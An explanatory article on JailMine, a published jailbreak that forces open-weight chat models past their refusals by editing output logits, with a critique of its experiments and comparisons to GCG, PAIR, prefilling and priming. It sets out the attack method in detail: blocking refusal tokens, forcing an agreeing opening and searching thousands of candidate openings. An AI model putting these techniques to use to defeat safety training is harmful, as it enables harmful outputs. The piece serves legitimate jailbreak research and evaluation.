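# JailMine: a jailbreak that controls a language model's output logits

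## How a chat model picks its words, refuses requests and is attacked

JailMine is a jailbreak, a method for making a chat model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. It works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Unlike most jailbreaks, it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. It controls how the reply begins by manipulating the scores from which the software picks each word. *Lockpicking LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced JailMine as a faster alternative to attacks that search for a special string to add to the prompt.

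The paper has seven authors at four universities. Yuxi Li and Kailong Wang, the corresponding author, are at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and Shengquan Chen is at Nankai University in Tianjin. Yi Liu, Ling Shi and Gelei Deng are at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Yuekang Li is at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. They posted the paper as a preprint on 20 May 2024 and revised it on 19 June. They write that they reported their findings to the developers of the models they attacked. They later rewrote the paper, on the same arXiv record, as *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment*. In that version they call the method SSAG and the tool that implements it VulMine. They kept the core procedure but compared it with five rival attacks instead of three.

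### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. One of JailMine's main targets is Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

When a user sends a prompt, the software cuts it into tokens and feeds them through the network. One pass produces a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The better a token fits as the next one, the higher its logit. Logits can be any number, negative ones included, so a function called softmax has to turn them into probabilities:

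$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a harmless example, a publisher runs a chat model for its readers and has trained it never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is. To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that only three tokens could come first in the reply.

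| First token | A reply it could open | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | "I cannot reveal the ending" | 6 | 403.4 | 97.6% |
| "Sure" | "Sure, here is how it ends" | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| "The" | "The murderer is the gardener" | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% |

(The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If the reader asked the same question many times, about one reply in 56 would begin with "Sure". Settings in the software can change those odds without changing the network. One setting, the temperature, is a number that divides all logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become 82.1%, 11.1% and 6.7%, so unlikely openings appear more often. Another setting limits the draw to the few tokens with the highest logits. A third, greedy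 decoding, always takes the top token, so the reader would get a refusal every time. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls how a token is chosen from the logits, because that step happens in ordinary code outside the network.

The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer text to produce logits for the next token. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit. The network cannot delete a token once the software has drawn it. If the first token is "Sure", continuations that comply with the request score much higher than they would have after "I". The model can still change course ("Sure, but I should not spoil it"), but only in later tokens.

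### How training produces a refusal

In its first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text, most of it from the internet, and it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards, mainly with two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust its parameters to make each token of those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the second model rates highly.

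Both techniques change the network's parameters, and therefore its logits, rather than adding a separate filter that checks the request. In the publisher's case, the untrained model might have given "I" a logit of 2, "Sure" a logit of 4 and "The" a logit of 1, so that about 84% of replies opened with "Sure". Training then raised the logit of "I" by four and lowered that of "Sure" by two. The network may still contain as much information about the murderer as before.

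Tung-Ling Li and Hongliang Liu (2025), who are not among JailMine's authors, measure this shift in *Logit-Gap Steering*. They take the highest logit of any refusing token at the first step of the reply and subtract the highest logit of any agreeing token. In the example, this gap is −2 before training and 4 after it. Li and Liu found that safety training widens the gap, which they treat as the safety margin for that prompt. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits, so a gap of 4 makes the refusing token $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the agreeing one. Changing the prompt or the logits directly so that the gap shrinks from 4 to 0 makes the two tokens equally likely.

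The margin is often wide enough for a model to refuse a plain harmful request. Li and colleagues gave five open-weight models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection, without any attack. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models gave harmful replies 0.00% of the time. The rate was 1.8% for Llama 3 8B, 9.6% for Gemma 7B and 20.5% for Mistral 7B. An attack on Mistral 7B therefore had much less resistance to overcome than one on Llama 2.

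The softmax gives every token a probability above zero unless its logit is minus infinity, which training does not produce, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Li and colleagues present it as an empirical finding that harmful answers remain among the model's candidates after safety training. For the first token, this follows from the softmax and would be true of any model. The stronger claim, that the model would still give a full harmful answer after an unlikely opening such as "Sure", needs evidence. A model could in principle assign "Sure" a small probability and also have learned to refuse after it.

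Research suggests that safety training changes many models' behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shortcut that training can take, and calls the result shallow safety alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) describes the same pattern, with probabilities at later positions staying close to those of the model before safety training. If that is right, a model that begins its reply without refusing continues much as it would have before safety training. Most of the protection then depends on the first words of the reply, so it makes sense that attackers target them.

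### Attacks that work through the prompt

The first version of the JailMine paper compares the method with three earlier attacks, all of which try to change the reply by changing the prompt. The one closest to JailMine in its aim is GCG, or Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker leaves the request as it is, adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens behind it, and chooses a target phrase with which the reply should begin. For the detective novel this could be "Sure, here is how it ends". A program then searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open with the target phrase. It keeps score with a loss function:

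$$L(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $s$ is the suffix, and $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the tokens of the target phrase. Each term measures how improbable one token of the phrase is in the model's output, given everything before it. The loss falls as the phrase becomes more likely, and would be zero if the phrase had probability 1.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible suffixes. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of twenty tokens, and roughly 640,000 of them differ from the current one in a single place. GCG shortens the list with gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the result of a calculation changes when one of its inputs changes slightly, and developers also use gradients to train models. GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix and uses it to estimate,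 for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much swapping in that token would lower the loss.

These estimates are crude because gradients describe very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a jump. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist promising swaps for each position. It then picks a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to find its true loss, and starts the next round from the suffix with the lowest loss.

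Those runs account for nearly all the computation. In the rewritten paper, Li and colleagues ran GCG with a suffix of 20 tokens, batches of 256 and 500 rounds, or up to 128,000 trial suffixes per request. In the first version, they cite JailbreakBench for an average of 256,000 queries against Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open-weight chat model. That is exactly 500 rounds of 512 trials, the batch size in GCG's original setup, so it looks like the total for a complete run and is probably a poor measure of how early a working suffix appears. Li and colleagues also write that the number of prompts GCG needs grows exponentially with the vocabulary. This seems wrong, or at least imprecise. The number of possible 20-token suffixes grows as the twentieth power of the vocabulary size, but the number of trials depends on the batch size and the number of rounds, which the attacker sets.

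*Dictionary Guided Sparse Logit Editing for Reliable Jailbreak Attacks* (Han, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also lists heavy computation among the drawbacks of gradient-based prompt search, and adds that the resulting prompts make no sense to a human reader. *Don't Say No* argues that the standard loss is a poor objective, partly because it ties the search to a target phrase fixed in advance for each request, and proposes penalising refusals as well as rewarding agreement. JailMine likewise combines an agreeing opening with the suppression of refusals, but without searching over prompts.

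The other two attacks need no gradients and produce readable prompts. PAIR has a second language model write a jailbreak prompt, then repeatedly read the target's reply and revise the prompt until a judge model rates the attempt a success. GPTFuzzer starts from human-written jailbreak prompts, has a language model vary them, and keeps the variants that work to vary again in later rounds.

### What access each attack requires

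PAIR and GPTFuzzer need only the target's text replies, so an attacker can use them on any chatbot that accepts messages. However, those replies provide limited feedback. Fu, Su and colleagues point out in *Steering Away from Refusal* that when a model answers every attempt with the same stock refusal, attacks such as PAIR provide no way to distinguish better prompts from worse ones. The logits might have changed considerably between two attempts even though the text stayed the same.

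Some services return output scores along with the text, usually as the logarithms of the token probabilities. An attacker who has these scores can see that a refusal is becoming less likely even while the model still refuses. *JULI*, by Wang, Hu and Wagner, presents an attack that relies only on such scores. It is designed for proprietary models, which customers use through a programming interface without access to the parameters or control over how the model generates text.

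JailMine requires the attacker to read the logits at each step, overwrite some of them before the software picks a token, and let the model continue from the result. Li and colleagues assume the attacker has only this access, and their method computes no gradients of the model under attack. GCG does compute gradients, so the attacker must have the model's parameters and enough memory to trace the calculation backwards through the whole network. In practice, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use either method, and the choice depends on how much time and computing power each one needs.

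Li and colleagues call JailMine a white-box attack, the usual term for an attack that uses a model's internals rather than its text replies. GCG is also a white-box attack, but its search produces text that the attacker can paste into the chat window of a different model, including one whose parameters are secret. The rewritten paper therefore lists closed models among GCG's targets. JailMine produces no such text, and the attacker must control the decoding every time the model writes a reply. The rewritten paper acknowledges that the method therefore does not apply to closed models such as GPT-4. OpenAI's interface allowed users to add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, but they had to set it in advance and could not adjust it as the model wrote.

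## How JailMine forces the opening of a reply

### Openings that lead to harmful replies

Before designing JailMine, Li and colleagues studied how an agreeing opening affects what a model writes next. They gave five open-weight models the 100 JailbreakBench requests in three forms: the bare request, the request followed by a short agreeing opening ("Sure! Here"), and the request followed by a full sentence agreeing to the specific task. They collected ten replies per prompt at temperature 1, and a judge model from Meta's Llama Guard family labelled each reply as harmful or safe.

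| Model | Bare request | Short opening | Full opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.00% | 8.20% | 8.95% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00% | 8.40% | 10.85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.80% | 35.15% | 41.55% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.60% | 14.90% | 18.65% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.50% | 58.35% | 76.85% |
| Average | 6.38% | 25.00% | 31.37% |

The short opening roughly quadrupled the average rate of harmful replies, and the full one raised it a little further. The averages hide large differences, though. With a full opening, Mistral 7B gave harmful replies about three times in four, while Llama 2 7B did so less than once in ten. (Ten replies to each of 100 requests should give multiples of 0.1%, and several of these figures are not, so the description of the study is probably incomplete.)

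A more important weakness is that Li and colleagues' experiment did not test their conclusion that forcing the model's output to start with agreement makes harmful content more likely. They put the agreeing opening in the prompt, as part of the user's message, so the model still chose the first token of its own reply. Other experiments do support their conclusion.

Li and colleagues also looked at the first ten tokens of every refusal and could sort 99.19% of refusals into four types. On average, 54.24% began with a statement that the model could not help, 33.48% with a reference to being an AI, 9.48% with an apology and 1.99% with a remark that the request was illegal or unethical. Individual models were more uniform. 91.04% of Mistral 7B's refusals began with a statement of inability, and 76.50% of Llama 2 13B's with a reference to being an AI. A short list of phrases therefore covers almost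 all the ways these models begin a refusal. JailMine uses such a list, and Li and colleagues call its entries denial tokens.

### From an agreeing sentence to a harmful reply

JailMine works in three phases. In the first, the model under attack writes a sentence agreeing to the request. Li and colleagues show it several example exchanges, each pairing a request with an agreeing sentence, then add the new request and the first two words of an agreeing reply. The model completes the sentence. If the reader asks how the detective novel ends, the sentence might be "Sure, here is how the novel ends:". This sentence has $k$ tokens.

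In the second phase, JailMine fixes those $k$ tokens as the start of the reply. It runs the model on the request and the agreeing sentence, sets the logits of the denial tokens to minus infinity, and picks one token at random from the $K$ tokens with the highest remaining logits. It fixes that token by setting its logit to plus infinity, then repeats these steps on the longer text until it has added $m$ tokens. JailMine does this $N$ times, starting from the end of the agreeing sentence each time. This produces $N$ candidate openings, which all begin with the same sentence and usually differ in their last $m$ tokens.

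The three-token example from the publisher's chat model shows what the two infinities do. The logits were 6 for "I", 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "The", which gave "Sure" a probability of 1.8%. If the software sets the logit of "I" to minus infinity, its exponential becomes zero and drops out of the softmax:

$$p_{\text{Sure}} = \frac{e^{2}}{0 + e^{2} + e^{1}} \approx 0.73$$

"Sure" rises to about 73% and "The" to about 27%, in the same ratio as before. Setting the logit of "Sure" to plus infinity instead makes its probability 1, whatever the other logits are. Strictly, this is a limit, since infinity divided by infinity is undefined, but a large finite number works just as well. For example, adding 200 to the logit of "Sure" would make it about $10^{85}$ times as likely as "I".

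Li and colleagues set $m$ to 5 because the refusal phrases they found were no longer than five tokens, and they set $N$ to 2,000. In the rewritten paper, they report that smaller values (3 and 1,000) lowered the success rate substantially, while larger ones (10 and 3,000) only took more time. They do not give $K$. If it were 10, there would be 100,000 possible five-token continuations, and JailMine would try at most 2% of them. The algorithm also does not specify how to exclude a phrase such as "I cannot", which spans several tokens. The software could exclude every token in the phrase or only the first, but either choice would also block some harmless text, such as a sentence in which a character in the novel says "I".

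In the third phase, JailMine chooses which candidate openings to try first. Building 2,000 openings takes about 10,000 runs of the model, one for each added token. Extending them all into 300-token replies would take about 600,000 runs. JailMine therefore ranks the openings with a sorting model, a small neural network that estimates how likely each one is to lead to a harmful reply.

To train the sorting model, Li and colleagues collected 1,000 replies, ten for each request in the preliminary study, and had the judge model label them. They kept only the first $m$ tokens after the agreeing sentence. An existing text-embedding model converts each fragment into 768 numbers, and the sorting model learns to predict from those numbers whether the complete reply was harmful. It can learn that some beginnings, such as the first step of a numbered list, tend to come before a harmful answer, but it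 cannot check whether a beginning fits the request because it receives only the fragment.

In the rewritten paper, Li and colleagues trained the sorting model on 300 of these fragments and tested it on the other 700. They report an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of harmful fragments that the model labels harmful with the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The result is hard to interpret because they do not report how many of the test fragments were harmful. If 85% were, a program that labelled every fragment harmful would also score 0.92.

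The software then tries the openings in ranked order, letting the model finish each reply and passing the result to the judge model. It stops at the first reply that the judge model labels harmful. If all 2,000 fail, it builds a new batch. The algorithm in the 2024 paper has no other way to stop, but Li and colleagues report some failures, so their experiments must have had a limit that the paper doesn't mention.

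JailMine excludes the denial tokens only while it builds the openings. When the model continues from an opening, every token is available again and sampling is normal, so the reply could still be a refusal, such as "Sure, here is how the novel ends: The murderer is someone I cannot name." JailMine doesn't prevent this, but relies on the judge model to reject the reply and then tries the next opening.

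### Errors in the 2024 description

The 2024 paper states the goal of the search as an optimisation problem, and the formula has the wrong sign:

$$\min_{\ell^{\,n+1},\dots,\,\ell^{\,n+m}} \; p\left(y \cap DT = \varnothing \mid x,\ \ell^{\,n+1},\dots,\ell^{\,n+m}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the $n$-token request, $\ell^{\,n+1}$ to $\ell^{\,n+m}$ are the logits that the attacker changes, $y$ is the reply and $DT$ is the set of denial tokens. The expression in brackets describes a reply that contains no denial tokens. The formula minimises the probability of such a reply, which would make refusals as likely as possible, but it should maximise it. Li and colleagues also write that setting the logits of the agreeing sentence to plus infinity ensures that its tokens "are not chosen", when it guarantees that they are. Both look like slips in the writing, because the algorithm itself is correct.

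Even with the sign corrected, the formula treats a reply without denial tokens as harmful, though such a reply can be harmless. In the sample reply that Li and colleagues print for JailMine, Llama 2 agrees to explain how to hurt people and then gives instructions for a barrel roll and a backflip. The algorithm needs the judge model to catch replies like this one, which neither refuse nor provide what was requested.

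### Why a forced token is the same as a prefilled one

Writing the start of a model's reply and letting it continue is known as prefilling. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define it formally. The attacker chooses the first $k$ tokens of the reply, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_k$, and the software starts drawing tokens only after them:

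$$y_{k+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k)$$

JailMine reaches the same distribution in more steps. At the first position, the network computes its logits, JailMine raises the logit of $\hat{y}_1$ to plus infinity, and the software picks $\hat{y}_1$ with certainty. The software then adds $\hat{y}_1$ to the text and runs the network again. The network takes only tokens as input, not the altered logits, so this second run gives the same result as if the attacker had typed $\hat{y}_1$ by hand. The same holds at every later position, so by position $k+1$ the model draws from the distribution in the formula.

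This applies to the $m$ extra tokens as well. Each of the 2,000 candidates is a piece of text, $k+m$ tokens long, that begins the reply. An attacker who had found a successful opening could restore the normal logits and prefill it. That would be slightly faster, because a network can process known text in one run instead of one run per token. JailMine is therefore prefilling combined with an automatic search for openings. The search does use the logits, both to find likely continuations and to exclude denial tokens.

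### What the attacker has to control

JailMine's attacker controls the logits at each step but leaves the model's parameters as they are. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, a paper on defending models against this kind of attack, describe the general operation as a function $A$. In the notation used here, it is

$$\ell'_t = A(\ell_t,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\ x)$$

where $\ell_t$ stands for all the logits at step $t$ and $\ell'_t$ for the altered ones. The change can depend on the tokens already in the reply, and therefore also on the position. JailMine needs this, because it has to force "Sure" at the first position and something else at the second.

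The logit bias in OpenAI's programming interface is more limited. On the models that support it, customers can set a number from −100 to 100 for each token, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI's reference documentation says the interface adds that number to the token's logit before sampling, so $\ell'_t = \ell_t + b$, with the same $b$ at every step. A bias of 100 on "Sure" would make every token "Sure" until the reply reached its length limit. A bias of 5 would raise its probability at the first position to about 73% in the example, but would also make "Sure" more likely in the middle of later sentences. No fixed set of numbers can make the model write the words of a sentence in order, which is why Li and colleagues say that their method does not work on GPT-4.

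A fixed bias is better suited to suppressing tokens, since a value of −100 almost entirely removes a token from the whole reply, which is more than JailMine does. Three months before JailMine appeared, *DeAL* (2024), a paper on steering models as they generate text, warned that attackers could exploit even limited access of this kind. It also noted that no provider offered full control of the logits at the time.

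Forcing tokens is equivalent to prefilling, so an attacker who has a finished opening doesn't need access to logits, only a service that lets the user write the start of the reply. *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) points out that a service can block such attacks by accepting text only for the user's side of the conversation and adding the rest of the input on its own server. This protection works for both open-weight and closed models, but not when attackers run the model themselves.

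### Earlier work on controlling the output

Researchers had published several attacks of this kind in the months before JailMine. In *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (October 2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues forced chosen tokens by adding 200 to their logits. Their method, later known as enforced decoding, makes the reply begin with a short agreeing phrase, then replaces negative words in the rest of the reply with their opposites, so that "sorry" becomes "glad". They added the replacement step because models sometimes refused even after an agreeing start.

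The researchers tested the method on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with GCG, and on four open-weight models, none of which was Meta's own Llama 2 chat model. A judge model rated between 68.65% and 91.15% of the replies as harmful. Most of the effect came from the agreeing phrase. On ChatGLM2, removing the phrase lowered the rate from 86.54% to 50.38%, while removing the word replacement lowered it only to 83.85%.

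In 2023, Huang and colleagues attacked models by changing their decoding settings. Rachidy and colleagues describe one of their techniques as lowering the logits of a fixed list of refusal words while the model writes. JailMine's exclusion of denial tokens is closely related, but it applies to only a few positions.

In December 2023, Vega and colleagues wrote the opening directly into the model's input instead of using logits, a method they called priming. A helper model without safety training wrote an agreeing sentence for each request, plus a few words of the answer that broke off mid-sentence. The researchers reasoned that a model partway through a complying sentence would be unlikely to switch to a refusal. In a test on 485 AdvBench requests, Llama Guard labelled 66.19% of Llama 2 7B's replies harmful, while one author, checking by hand, counted 90.89%. With only the agreeing sentence,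 the hand count was 35.32%. On Vicuna 7B the extra words made almost no difference (85.57% against 85.36%, according to Llama Guard), so they seem to matter mainly for models that are harder to jailbreak. Vega and colleagues also observed that some replies counted as harmful gave only very general, and possibly wrong, information.

These results help explain the low figures for Llama 2 in JailMine's preliminary study. The rate was 8.95% with a full sentence of agreement in the prompt, far below the 35.32% with one in the reply, which suggests that the sentence's position matters a great deal. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the requests and the judge models differ.

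*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (2023) had already described a method that tries several continuations. It ranks the possible next tokens by their logits, fixes each in turn as the start of a sentence and lets the model continue. It may have to force tokens repeatedly, because a model can break off after a first harmful sentence. JailMine forces tokens only at the start of the reply and, if the model then refuses, tries a different opening.

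Neither version of the JailMine paper cites the work of Vega, Zhang or Huang and their colleagues. Compared with these attacks, JailMine's contribution is how it finds an opening. The target model writes the agreeing sentence itself, so the attacker needs no helper model. The target model also supplies the next five tokens, which serve the same purpose as the broken-off words in priming. JailMine tries many versions of these tokens, where Vega and colleagues used one, and the sorting model learns from past replies which versions to try first. A comparison with plain prefilling would be the natural test of this method, but the three rival attacks in the 2024 paper all work through the prompt. The closest substitute is the paper's test of JailMine with some of its parts removed.

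## What the authors' experiments measured

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues tested JailMine on the five open-weight models from their preliminary study, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and JailbreakBench (100), and compared JailMine with GCG, GPTFuzzer and PAIR. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which an attack obtained a reply that the judge model, Llama Guard 2, labelled harmful.

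The rewritten paper keeps only the AdvBench results and adds comparisons with two rival attacks, LAA and COLD-Attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion introduced LAA in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). It combines a prompt template with a random search for a suffix that makes an agreeing first token such as "Sure" more likely. COLD-Attack also produces a suffix, but uses controlled text generation instead of random search.

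### Success rates

| Model | JailMine | GCG | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | LAA | COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 35% | 54% | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 38% | 58% | 12% | 78% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 90% | 75% | 68% | 65% | 88% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| Average | 96% | 69% | 70% | 48% | 81% | 63% |

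No other method beat JailMine on any model, but GCG tied with it on Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and LAA came within two points of it on Gemma. Almost 90% of JailMine's average lead over GCG comes from the two Llama 2 models. Almost all of the methods worked well on Mistral 7B.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also found low success rates for GCG on Llama 2. On the 7B model, with 50 AdvBench requests, GCG succeeded 34% of the time when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 18% of the time under a stricter judge. So Li and colleagues do not seem to have run GCG in a way that made it weaker than usual.

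The figures for LAA are more doubtful. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all five of these models, but Li and colleagues found 60% to 90%. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4, and sometimes adapted the template to the model and restarted the search several times, whereas Li and colleagues ran LAA with its default settings. If a well-tuned LAA succeeds every time, JailMine's success rate is no higher.

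Li and colleagues also report p-values between about $10^{-55}$ and $10^{-12}$ for JailMine's advantage over each rival attack. Their test could not give a p-value below 1/32 if the five models were the only observations, so they must have compared results on individual requests. The small p-values make it very unlikely that JailMine's lead is due to chance, but they don't show whether the attacks were tested on equal terms.

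Some of the success rates are odd. The unrounded figure for GPTFuzzer on Llama 2 13B is 58.36%, which would be about 303.5 requests out of 520, and PAIR has exactly the same figure on Llama 3. Averaging several runs could produce such fractions, but Li and colleagues describe repeated runs in this comparison only for PAIR, with four per request, which would not explain GPTFuzzer's figure. These oddities are too small to change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of one or two percentage points.

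### Running times and the 86% saving

The 2024 paper gives the average time per request on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Attack | Seconds per request | Time saved by JailMine |
|---|---|---|
| JailMine | 757 | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 2,017 | 62% |
| PAIR | 2,473 | 69% |
| GCG | 10,956 | 93% |

JailMine therefore takes about 13 minutes and GCG about three hours. The paper advertises an average saving of 86%, which does not appear in the table because it compares JailMine with the average of its three rivals:

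$$\text{saving} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{M}\left(1 - \frac{t_{\text{JailMine}}(M)}{\frac{1}{3}\left(t_{\text{GCG}}(M) + t_{\text{GPTFuzzer}}(M) + t_{\text{PAIR}}(M)\right)}\right)$$

Here $t(M)$ is the time an attack needs on model $M$, and the sum runs over the five models. The averages in the table give nearly the same result, since the three rival attacks take 5,149 seconds on average and JailMine takes 757, which is 85% less. GCG accounts for 71% of the rivals' combined time, so the 86% figure mostly reflects how slow GCG is. JailMine takes 62% less time than GPTFuzzer on average, but it is slower on Mistral 7B, where it needs 369 seconds and GPTFuzzer needs 224. The rewritten paper repeats the 86% figure but describes it as the time saved over existing "token-level methods", which GPTFuzzer and PAIR are not.

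The times also depend on how often an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues found that all the attacks tended to be faster on Mistral and Llama 3, where success rates were highest. This would be expected if an attack stops once it succeeds and otherwise runs to its limit. The times for PAIR and GPTFuzzer probably also include delays from an online service, because Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to evaluate PAIR's attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo to write GPTFuzzer's variations.

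At 10,956 seconds per request, running GCG on all 520 requests and all five models would take about 330 days on one A100. Li and colleagues describe a server with two A100s, which would have needed more than five months for GCG alone. They may have also used other machines or timed only a sample of the requests, but they mention neither.

### What each part of the opening contributes

JailMine forces the model to begin its response with two parts, an agreeing sentence and five further tokens that JailMine finds by search. Li and colleagues tested each part alone on AdvBench.

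| Model | Both parts | Agreeing sentence only | Searched tokens only | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 36% | 23% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 1% |
| Gemma 7B | 90% | 76% | 35% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 97% | 93% | 15% |
| Average | 96% | 69% | 52% | 5% |

On Llama 3 and Mistral, the agreeing sentence accounts for nearly all of JailMine's success, and the search adds little more than one percentage point. On the Llama 2 models, the search adds about 60 points. The search therefore matters mainly for models that keep refusing after an agreeing start.

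Forcing only the agreeing sentence amounts to plain prefilling, which the main results don't compare against. Its average, in the middle of this table, is 69%, the same as GCG's. If these figures come from a single reply per request, an attacker could match GCG's average in seconds by typing one sentence at the start of the reply.

Li and colleagues do not state how many replies they allowed in this test. They may have allowed only one, since the 38% on Llama 2 7B is close to the 35% that Vega and colleagues counted by hand when they prefilled an agreeing sentence on the same model. In that case, the rise from 38% to 96% could come from the five extra searched tokens or from the many attempts, and the test cannot separate the two. If Li and colleagues instead gave the sentence as many tries as the full method, the rise came from the searched tokens.

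They also did not test JailMine without its sorting model, so the experiments don't show how much of the time saving comes from ranking the openings. The ranking affects only how soon JailMine reaches an opening that works, not whether any of the 2,000 work.

### The number of tries

The attacks had very different numbers of chances to succeed. GCG produced one reply per request, using its final suffix. PAIR had up to 100 attempts, in four runs of five parallel conversations with up to five rounds each. GPTFuzzer had up to 500 queries, and JailMine could try 2,000 openings before building a new batch.

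Nguyen and colleagues give the probability of at least one success in $K$ independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability $p$:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With 2,000 tries, a 0.16% chance of success per try would be enough for an overall success rate of 96%. JailMine probably needs far fewer tries for most requests, but Li and colleagues do not report how many it used.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise an earlier comparison with the same flaw. Huang and colleagues had reported that changing the decoding settings of Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG. Their method chose the best of 392 replies, while GCG again had only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which Li and colleagues could also have used. GCG tries a new suffix in each of its 500 rounds, so researchers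 could take 392 of those suffixes and count a success if any of them works.

Repeated tries can produce harmful replies even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and collected 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8. A judge model following strict criteria found at least one harmful reply for half the requests, and the share was about 42% in an informal check by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model with 50 replies per request at temperature 2. Their figure is less informative because they found that many of their requests, which came from an earlier study, were harmless, such as questions about using dating apps.

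JailMine's 96% is well above the 42% to 50% for repeated asking, so the forced opening probably helps a great deal. It is much less clear whether JailMine beats repeated prefilling. On Llama 2 7B, the agreeing sentence alone succeeded for 38% of requests. If that came from single tries and all requests were equally difficult, seven tries would be enough to reach 96%. Some requests are certainly harder than others, so the real number would be higher, perhaps much higher. However, JailMine runs the model about 10,000 times to build its openings before it begins its first complete reply. With that many runs, an attacker using plain prefilling could collect 33 ordinary replies of 300 tokens each.

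Struppek and colleagues compared replies with and without prefilling on equal terms. For each request, they collected 115 replies of each kind and counted successes in the same way. The right baseline for JailMine would be a third set, with 115 tries of a single agreeing sentence.

### The judge inside the search

JailMine searches until Llama Guard labels a reply harmful, and Li and colleagues count that label as a success. If Llama Guard wrongly labels a reply harmful, the search ends and the success rate rises. GCG and PAIR don't have this advantage, because GCG doesn't use Llama Guard during its search and PAIR used GPT-4 for feedback.

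Li and colleagues write that their judge, Llama Guard 2, detects nearly 100% of toxic content. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found it less reliable in *JailbreakBench*, which compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. Llama Guard 2 agreed with the experts 87.7% of the time, missed 10.9% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the harmless ones.

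An error rate of 13.2% is tolerable when each request gets one reply, but a search checks many replies, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51% for five harmless replies and 94% for twenty. In practice the errors are not independent, and a plain refusal is much easier to recognise than a vague or irrelevant answer. But JailMine suppresses plain refusals, which leaves the judge with more of the difficult cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, reports that judge models often err by relying on surface cues such as "sure" and "here is a tutorial", which are typical of the sentences that JailMine forces. Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the prefilled text from their judges.

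The usual remedy is to use one judge for the search and another for the final score. Chao and colleagues do not let attacks submitted to JailbreakBench use the benchmark's own judge. Separating the judges may not change the results much, since the success rate fell only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate model to select the best reply. But they reused the setup of Huang and colleagues, who had trained the two models on the same kind of data, so both models probably made similar mistakes.

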